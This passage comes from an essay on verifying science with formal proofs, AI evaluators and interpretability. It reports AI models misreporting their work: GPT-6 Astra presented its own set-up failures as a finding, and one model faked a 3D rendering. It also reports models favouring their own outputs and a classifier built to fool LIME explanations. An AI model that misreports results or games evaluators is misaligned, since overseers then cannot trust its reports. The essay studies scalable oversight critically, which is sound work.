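On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. Reading it at the same speed would take about 26 days instead of 16 years. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels accepted this version too, and that its theorems are worded exactly as in the original. The theorems include the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians use these relatives of the zeta function to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

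The rewriting shows that a proof's length can depend more on how somebody wrote it than on the theorem. One person could not reasonably survey 17 million lines, but a determined expert might get through 76,000, so much of what made the original proof opaque was unnecessary. However, ten seconds is very little time to spend on a hard line of mathematics, and both versions also use Mathlib, which has another 2.5 million lines.

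Following every line of the proof would still not be the same as understanding it. With help from AI systems, Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, but it does not yet fully prove any of them in ordinary mathematical terms. Some mathematicians object that a correct proof nobody can explain misses much of the point of mathematics. That objection concerns the proof's value and gives no reason to doubt the theorem.

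People's grounds for believing the theorem are still partly empirical, as Tymoczko could point out, because they depend on certain computers having worked properly. But it is extremely unlikely that several separately written checkers, running on different machines, all accepted the same faulty proof. Referees are probably much more likely to miss an error in a long conventional paper, as Kempe's readers did for eleven years.

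Checking may become harder as proofs grow. De Moura mentions one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of using outside checkers will not work at that size. Even now, few people have the computers needed to check large proofs. Xena describes running out of memory while compiling the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and finishing only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores. If only the largest companies could afford to check their own proofs, everyone else would have to take their word for the results.

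### Why this works only partly for empirical science

A formal proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. In pure mathematics that is usually enough, because the assumptions are axioms and definitions that people have chosen. In empirical science, at least some assumptions are about the world, and a proof checker cannot determine whether those are true.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. According to Hales, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that solutions to these equations can "blow up" under an outside force, meaning that the predicted speeds become infinite, and published a formal proof in Lean. The theorem is about the equations rather than real water, which consists of molecules and cannot flow infinitely fast. If a calculation for real water blew up, physicists would conclude that the equations no longer described it.

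Proofs can still help with verification, which means checking that a simulation solves its equations correctly. For a climate model such as HadCM3, mathematicians might prove that a piece of the program solves its equations to within a stated error. This would rule out larger numerical errors in that piece as the source of a wrong prediction, making it easier to find errors in the equations themselves. But the proof could not show that the equations treat clouds correctly, so researchers would still have to compare the model with observations.

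Formal verification could have saved Ariane 5, but only if engineers had assumed the correct limit on the rocket's horizontal velocity, which they would have had to work out from knowledge of the rocket and its flight path. If they had used Ariane 4's limit, the proof would have been valid but the rocket would still have been lost.

Learned models are even harder to verify, because people often cannot define a correct answer exactly. Engineers can prove that the final layer of ECMWF's AIFS never outputs negative rainfall, since "not negative" has an exact definition. They may also be able to prove that changing each pixel of a particular photograph by no more than a small amount will not change the label an image classifier gives it. But they cannot prove that the classifier labels otters correctly, because nobody has a formal definition that separates photographs of otters from all others.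 To delegate this kind of evaluation, people have to use less certain checkers, including other AI models.

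## Using AI systems to evaluate other AI systems

If people cannot assess a scientific method, they may also be unable to assess an AI system that evaluates it. For example, a journal that is short of referees might ask an AI system to review its submissions, but editors who cannot tell whether a paper is sound may not be able to tell whether the review is sound either. They could have a second system check the first and a third check the second, but this leads to a regress, because they would have the same difficulty assessing each new checker.

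The chain has to end in something that people have good reason to trust, which could be:

- *a simpler checker*, which people can examine or test thoroughly, such as the kernel of a proof assistant
- *an easier task*, where checking an answer takes much less work or skill than finding it
- *independent errors*, where evaluators rarely fail on the same cases, so their agreement is good evidence even if nobody can follow how any of them works

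### Checking a matrix product

Arithmetic provides a clear example of an easier task. A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, the schoolbook method uses n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the product, or n³ altogether. Suppose that a powerful computer returns a matrix C as the answer. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check C without multiplying A by B:

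1. Toss a coin n times to make a list r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r and compare the two answers.

If C is the right product, the answers always match. If C is wrong, they may still match by luck. For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose that the computer returned 51 instead of 50. There are four possible lists:

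| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fails |

The wrong answer passes half the time, and no wrong answer of any size can pass more often. Suppose that C has an error in column j of some row. Whatever the other numbers in r are, changing the jth from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two answers in that row by the size of the error. The gap can therefore be zero for at most one of the two values, so a wrong product passes one round with probability at most 1/2. With new coin tosses each round, it passes 20 rounds with probability at most 1/2<sup>20</sup>, which is less than one in a million.

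Each round takes three multiplications of a matrix by a list, or 3n² ordinary multiplications. For n = 10,000, 20 rounds take about 6 billion multiplications, while the schoolbook product takes a trillion. The guarantee holds no matter how the computer arrived at C, as long as it had no information about the coin tosses when it produced C.

Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, so someone could use this test to check an image classifier's arithmetic, though not whether its label was right.

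### Questioning a more powerful machine

In an *interactive proof*, a *verifier* with limited abilities questions a much more powerful *prover*, whom the verifier does not trust. Suppose a colour-blind person has two balls that look identical to them, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to the friend again and asks whether they were swapped. A friend who sees two colours can always answer correctly, but if the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and will get 20 answers in a row right less than once in a million attempts.

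The verifier then has very good reason to believe in a difference they cannot see. People might similarly confirm that an AI system can tell two types of tumour apart, even if no pathologist can see how they differ. They would still have to find out whether the difference matters to patients.

Around 1990 computer scientists proved that interactive proofs let a fast verifier check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. The method requires a precisely stated problem, and the prover may need enormous computing power.

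It also assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person who questions a language model before deciding whether to accept its answer. The paper's guarantees depend on limits on how often each round's check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these limits are 50% and 10%, a false claim passes a round at most 60% of the time, and the chance that it passes 20 rounds is at most about one in 27,000.

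Mistakes by the person are a greater problem when the claim is true. If a person's mistake can make a true claim fail a round, and they reject any claim that fails once, they will reject a true claim about 88% of the time over 20 rounds. To avoid this, they would have to tolerate a few failures and run more rounds to compensate. These calculations also assume mistakes are independent across rounds, but someone who has misunderstood the question may make the same mistake every time.

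### Debate before a human judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, who could be a person. A judge who can't find a flaw in an argument may still recognise it once the other system points it out.

In principle, this could settle even the sum of 10<sup>18</sup> numbers that would take one person 32 billion years to check. Suppose two systems report different totals. The judge asks each system for the subtotals of the first and second halves, and checks that they add up to the total it reported. Since the totals differ, the systems must disagree about at least one half. The judge picks a half they disagree about and asks them to divide it again. After about 60 divisions, they disagree about a single recorded number, which the judge can look up. If one system has reported correct subtotals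 throughout, the judge will side with it after an hour or two of easy arithmetic.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes having AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a judge can check, because judging a contest of persuasion is hard. The paper notes that early debate experiments, which used reading comprehension questions, often failed to make judges more accurate.

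*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed results of later experiments on debate. Debate beat advice from a single AI system when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. When the debaters lacked that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting judges answer on their own, and one study found that it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at classifying the answers.

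Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements (the false one half the time), accuracy hardly changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

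This is evidence that debate helps, but an individual judge's verdict was still a poor guide to the truth, since tossing a coin would have scored 50%. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when several judges voted and the researchers weighted the votes. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this increase was not statistically significant in their own test.

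AI judges gained less from debate than people did. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. An AI judge would therefore be a doubtful choice for the final evaluator in the chain, even though before debate both models were far more accurate than the people.

Debate may also work least well on the strongest AI systems, where people need it most. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a study in which Engels and colleagues compared ways of overseeing AI systems in four games. Debate succeeded more often than the other methods at a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but every method succeeded less often as the system became stronger.

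### Questions without a decisive test

Freivalds's test works because a correct matrix product has an exact definition and a random check has a good chance of catching any error. Most scientific judgements have neither feature. For example, a referee may have to decide whether a control group was suitable, or whether the researchers overlooked another explanation. A study can have a fatal flaw of this type without containing any contradiction for a checker to find.

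Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set the limit on their output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone reading only the conclusions could easily have believed them. To find the mistake, a checker had to look at the set-up and know what a sensible limit would be.

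Checking can take nearly as much skill as doing the work. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the example of an AI judge of freelance projects that could catch a model's faked rendering of a 3D design only by opening the design and inspecting its geometry. *Statistical Proof as a Window into Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from eight research problems in statistics. AI help shifted the expertise that the proofs required to stating the problem and verifying the result, but did not reduce it. The demands on people in those two steps may even increase.

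Experts also disagree about what the correct verdict would be. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2014 and 2021 at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same papers. In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An AI reviewer that agreed perfectly with one committee would have disagreed with the other about many papers, so agreement with human decisions is a poor measure of an AI reviewer's quality.

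### AI systems as peer reviewers

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes an AI system that reviewed all 22,977 main-track papers at the AAAI-26 conference in less than a day. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews to human ones in some respects, including technical accuracy. But their preference is weak evidence that the reviews were right, because they may not have known about errors the reviews missed.

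Kim and colleagues looked at individual criticisms instead. They asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 of them, from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, significant and well supported:

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human for each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
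| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. Only GPT-5.2's lead in the last column was statistically significant. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, which may have raised their averages by leading them to leave out weaker points. Newer models may do better.

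The scientists' ratings are an imperfect reference standard. When two scientists rated the same criticisms, they agreed 85.8% of the time about which were correct, but they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance because they called most criticisms correct.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI reviewers against a firmer standard by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. To notice an omission, a reviewer has to know what should have been there. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the pooled result may overstate how useful the systems would be to an editor, who would have to read every objection from every system.

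### Models that grade their own work

Models often overrate their own work. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a second round of results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). People graded the work of six models by hand against the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of automatic benchmarks. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. If Epoch had relied on the models' grades, it might have concluded that they could replace its staff.

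Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured this preference in medicine. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. To allow for the possibility that a model's answer really was the best, the researchers compared rankings of the same answer:

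self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

If a model ranks its own answer third and the other judges rank it fifth on average, its self-preference is two positions. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the effect only slightly, so it does not seem to depend on that information.

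Some of this apparent self-preference may be ordinary error. A model that has wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy will give that answer and then mark it correct. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tried to separate such errors from favouritism by comparing each judge with others of similar ability. Nearly all of the apparent self-preference disappeared on a set of mathematics problems, but on a broad multiple-choice test, seven of eleven models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

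The cause matters for fixing the problem, but either cause makes a model a poor judge of its own mistakes. Using more capable models may not help. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

### Evaluators that make the same mistakes

One remedy is to have a different model check the work. How much this helps depends on whether the two models fail on the same cases. Suppose two evaluators each miss 10% of errors. If their failures are independent, the second will miss 10% of the errors that the first missed, so together they will miss 1%. If they fail on exactly the same cases, together they will still miss 10%.

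Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the evaluators' error rates are p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of cases on which both are wrong is

p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ√[p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)].

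When both error rates are 10%, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ:

| Correlation (ρ) | Errors that both miss | Out of 1,000 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10 |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 33 |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 42 |
| 1 (same cases) | 10% | 100 |

The two middle values come from the paper, which tested 15 models on true and false claims. It used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity, and found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Choosing a checker from another family therefore helps, but in the table it reduces missed errors only from 42 to 33. Halving both error rates would reduce missed errors to about 20, even at the higher correlation. In the paper's experiment, changing families made almost no difference to how often both models accepted the same false claim.

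Adding more evaluators has limited value too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence supported another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference standard was the majority opinion of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the answer is 2.18. Even a panel of a million such judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

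A majority vote of the nine AI judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges had erred independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. Still, a scientist who saw all nine models agree would probably take their agreement as much stronger evidence than it was.

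Other studies suggest that shared errors are widespread among AI systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors, as did models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different type of AI judge and found that the two tended to make mistakes in the same cases. Kim and colleagues found a similar overlap in peer review, where two AI reviewers made the same criticism in 21% of comparisons, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

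These results are consistent with Litvak's, where several systems together caught many more errors than the best one alone. Litvak counted an error as caught if any system found it, so even small differences between systems helped. A majority vote discards any error that most systems miss. Collecting every objection and checking each one is therefore better for finding errors, if someone has the time and skill.

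An editor could also use both human and AI reviewers, since each group can find problems that the other misses. In Kim and colleagues' study, 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms appeared in no human review, and 82% of these were correct. Three AI reviewers together made only 46% of the criticisms that human reviewers had made.

#### Errors that show up without an answer key

People can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that accept both have made the same mistake.

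People can easily apply this test to a more capable system, but it gives only a minimum for the number of errors that models share. Suppose that two models are given 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim. Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in six of those they also accept the true claim. The test detects those six shared errors. In the other four pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which the test cannot distinguish from a correct answer. The test is least useful for models that have learned to be consistent, because nearly all of their remaining errors are of this kind.

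### People as the final check

People can often evaluate an AI evaluator when the only obstacle is the volume of work. Kim and colleagues had 65,704 pairs of criticisms and wanted to know how many made the same point. They labelled 164 pairs themselves, and GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict on 92.7% of them. It recognised 87.1% of the matching pairs and 96.8% of the others. They then let it judge all the pairs and corrected the totals for these error rates:

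true share = (reported share + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1)

For example, if GPT-5.4 reported that 5% of pairs matched, the corrected figure would be about 2%, because many of the reported matches would be false positives. With this correction, the chain of AI systems evaluating other AI systems ends with people, who could judge any single pair but not all 65,704.

Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when an AI judge is no better than the system it evaluates, no statistical correction can reduce the number of correct labels that people must supply by more than half. A laboratory that needed 1,000 expert labels to evaluate a new model would still need at least 500. An AI judge therefore saves the least work when developers use it to evaluate the most capable models.

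If the task is beyond people's skill, their labels may be wrong too. Researchers can study this situation by choosing tasks that are too hard for the judges but not for the researchers, an approach known as *sandwiching*. The debate experiments with 507 people roughly followed this approach. Most participants knew little about the topics, but Carro and colleagues knew which statements were true, so they could measure how much the debates helped.

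It is harder to measure how well experts detect errors in AI work that exceeds their own abilities. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which machine learning researchers look for 36 planted errors in an AI-written paper. Everyone receives the same paper and code. Some work with an AI auditor, while others may search the code but not use AI tools, so the comparison can show how many more errors people find with help. However, each group has only four people, so one unusually careful reader could change the result.

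AI help can also make experts less accurate, as it did for radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms. An experiment on error detection should therefore count both the real errors that people find with an AI auditor's help and the false alarms that they accept from it. It should also record which errors people stop looking for once they have the auditor's list.

Planted errors are also limited to kinds that people already know about, because somebody has to think of them first. An expert who finds all 36 has shown that they can recognise those kinds. An AI system that works with unfamiliar concepts may make other kinds of mistakes, which a test like this would not reveal.

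## Making methods interpretable to people

Having another AI system evaluate a method doesn't make the method easier to understand. Interpretability research tries to let people see how a method produces its outputs. Developers can build a model simple enough to understand directly, add explanations to a more complex one, or study a trained network's internal activity to find out what it represents.

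### A model simple enough to read

Patients in intensive care can have seizures with no outward signs. Doctors detect these with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, but many hospitals lack the staff and money to monitor every patient continuously. The 2HELPS2B score helps them decide how long to monitor each one. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, describe its six items:

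| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief bursts of fast rhythmic activity | 2 |
| Certain repeating patterns, such as discharges on one side of the brain | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than twice a second | 1 |
| Extra sharp, fast or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |

A score of 0 means a seizure risk below 5%, and one hour of monitoring is enough. A score of 1 means a risk of about 12% and requires 12 hours, while a score of 2 or more means a risk above 25% and requires 24 hours. Suppose a patient has had a seizure before and has one-sided discharges that repeat 2.5 times a second. The score is 3, so the patient needs 24 hours. The doctor can also see that the advice would be the same without the earlier seizure, because the score would still be 2. Beisbart found this kind of understanding missing in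 climate simulations, where nobody can easily work out how a change would affect the result.

Algorithms can choose the items and points for such scores. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) describes a seizure score for intensive care that researchers built with Massachusetts General Hospital using machine learning. But these scores are simple because people do some of the work beforehand. Neurologists need long training to recognise the EEG patterns that the seizure score uses, and a computer might need a neural network to find them in the raw recording.

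### LIME and the wolves in the snow

When a model is too complicated to read, developers can try to explain one prediction at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a widely used method for this called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). To explain why a classifier labelled a photograph "wolf", LIME goes through these steps:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
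2. Make many copies, each with some of the patches greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its output.
4. Fit a simple model that gives each patch a weight.
5. Show the user the patches with the largest weights.

In the fourth step, LIME looks for the weights that minimise

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²,

where f(z) is the classifier's output for copy z and g(z) is the simple model's. The factor π(z) is larger for copies that are closer to the original, so the simple model has to be accurate only near the photograph in question. LIME also limits the number of patches it uses, to keep the explanation short.

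As an invented example, take a photograph with only three patches:

| Greyed out | Classifier's probability of "wolf" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.92 |
| Head | 0.90 |
| Body | 0.88 |
| Snow | 0.12 |

The simple model 0.06 + 0.02 × head + 0.04 × body + 0.80 × snow fits all four results, where each patch counts as 1 when visible and 0 when grey. The classifier therefore responds almost entirely to the snow.

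Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In the 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

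Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same photographs a second time, since no comparison group looked at them again without explanations. The fault was also fairly easy to find, as nearly half of the students had noticed the snow unaided.

The researchers also trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of its test messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in the messages' headers. In the training data, 99% of the messages that contained "Posting" were about atheism. The test messages came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so the test could not reveal the problem. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%.

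### Explanations that mislead

LIME's simple model only approximates the classifier, so it can misrepresent it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that used at most ten features per prediction, and it recovered more than 90% of the features that mattered. Nobody can run the same test on a large network, because the correct list of features is unknown.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that explanations of black box models must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation matched the model in every case, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about it in the other 10%, and users usually can't tell which ones. Even perfect agreement would not show that the two work in the same way. An explanation might reproduce a model's predictions by using a person's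 race, when the model used only age and criminal record, which are correlated with race.

An explanation can also leave out too much. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". They look almost the same, because they show which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and found that some saliency methods still produced maps similar to the originals.

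Developers could exploit these weaknesses. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that based its decisions on race but looked harmless in LIME's explanations. The classifier distinguished real cases from LIME's altered copies, and for the copies it used a rule that ignored race.

Plausible explanations can also make people trust a wrong answer. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. LIME highlighted the fretboard, and the researchers noted that such an explanation increases trust in the classifier even when its top answer is wrong. That trust might be reasonable if the question is whether the network is generally sensible, but it does not help someone who needs to know which type of guitar is in the photograph. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's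 advice whether or not it was correct. People did better with the advice than without it, but adding explanations did not improve their results further.

People may also apply what they learn about one AI system to another. *Transferable XAI* (2026) reports that users of several related systems tended to overgeneralise in this way, and links this to overreliance.

### Breaking a network's activity into features

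LIME treats the classifier as a sealed box. Other researchers study a network's internal activity, where a single unit usually takes part in representing many things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It takes the activity of one layer as a list of numbers, x, and turns it into a longer list of features, f, nearly all of which are zero. It then uses the features to reconstruct the original list as closely as it can. Training minimises

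‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> + …),

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first part penalises errors and the second penalises using many features at once. The developer chooses λ, which sets the balance between them.

Suppose a layer has two units with activity (3, 4). The autoencoder has learned three features: "fur" adds (1, 0), "feathers" adds (0, 1) and "water" adds (0.6, 0.8). It could reconstruct the activity exactly with 3 of fur and 4 of feathers, or with 5 of water. The amounts add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours using only water.

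People have to name the autoencoder's features themselves. They look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and guess what those inputs have in common. They can then test the guess by turning the feature up or down inside the original network. If the husky classifier had a "snow" feature, for example, removing it should change many of the "wolf" labels. Some features are hard to name, and a name that fits the strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones. The autoencoder's reconstruction is also imperfect, and the part it misses could affect the network's output.

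In biology, people can sometimes check a feature against independent knowledge. In 2025, Elana Simon and James Zou published work applying sparse autoencoders to ESM-2, a network trained on protein sequences. In a single layer, they found up to 2,548 features that matched known biological concepts, compared with at most 46 individual units. Some features were active in proteins whose database entries did not list the matching concept. In one case, a second database confirmed that the protein contained the short sequence pattern the feature matched. The discovery was modest because other biologists already knew of the pattern, but it shows how studying a network can produce a claim that people can test without the network. The research on retinas went further, because it suggested new differences between men's and women's eyes that doctors learned to use.

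### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin thinks that people should stop trying to explain black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. One of her main examples is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm called CORELS produced a much shorter rule from data on one Florida county. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

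- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. On the Florida data, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, though CORELS solved this problem in under a minute.

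People also make fewer clerical mistakes with a short rule. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>, or about 73%. With three entries it is about 3%. Judges can also see what a readable rule leaves out, whereas Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime.

Rudin's other argument comes from experience predicting failures in New York's electricity grid. The accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. But engineers could read the simpler models and point out mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have. Similarly, she argues that if an X-ray network had been readable, or even just explained, people would have noticed that it relied on the word "portable", which appeared on images from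 one type of machine.

She suggests a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies that sell black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

How often Rudin's rule would apply depends on how often a readable model can match a black box. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025), she argues that this is common when chance strongly affects the outcome, as with crime or loan repayment. Many different models then predict about equally well, and a large collection of good models is likely to include a simple one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives an example from a competition to explain black boxes that predicted credit risk. A single decision tree matched the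 black boxes, with an accuracy of about 72%, although the organisers had believed that no readable model could.

Newer black boxes have made this harder to maintain. *Foundation models* for tables are neural networks trained in advance on many tables and then applied to new ones. TabArena, a public ranking by Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), compares methods on 51 real datasets using Elo, the chess rating system. A 400-point lead means a method should win about 91% of its comparisons. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the developers of one foundation model, every method in TabArena's top ten was either a foundation model or an automated system that combines several models.

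*TabAbax* (2026) reports November results for a separate set of 98 classification datasets. The leader, Kumo-Tabular, had 1,405 points, and the best linear model, which adds up weighted factors, had 949. With a 456-point gap, Kumo-Tabular should beat the linear model on about 93% of datasets.

These figures are weaker evidence against Rudin than they look. Elo ratings depend on how often a method wins, so a lead of 0.1% on a dataset counts as much as a lead of 10%. Rudin also considers linear models too simple for most purposes, because they force a risk to rise or fall steadily with age. She prefers models that give each factor its own curve, such as explainable boosting machines. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method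 was consistently best at classification. The study compared readable methods only with one another, so it does not measure how far they trail the foundation models.

Direct comparisons suggest that the loss is often small:

- *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents a foundation model that predicts by taking a weighted average of past cases and shows the weights. On 55 datasets its accuracy was within 0.2% of the black box it came from. However, users can see only which past cases counted most. They cannot see why the network considered those cases similar.
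- *XNNTab* (2025) presents a network for tables that uses a sparse autoencoder to make its features readable. It did about as well as an ordinary neural network on seven datasets. XGBoost, a black box that combines many decision trees, beat it on six of them, usually by a small margin. The largest gap was 0.942 to 0.878 on a score that combines precision and recall.

#### Medicine

Rudin's argument is weakest for images and language, where she accepts that complex networks perform far better. Much of medical AI analyses images, and no rule short enough to fit on a card can find a tumour in a mammogram. If a black box found 90% of 1,000 cancers and a readable model found 85%, choosing the readable model would mean missing 50 more cancers. Alex John London's comparison of medical AI with drugs also supports choosing the black box. Rudin's proposed rule would allow that choice, because it excludes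 black boxes only when a readable model performs equally well. Her disagreement with London is therefore mainly about how often readable models match black boxes.

Readable models may also improve doctors' decisions less than their supporters hope. In 2021 Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of flats with a model's help. Those who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

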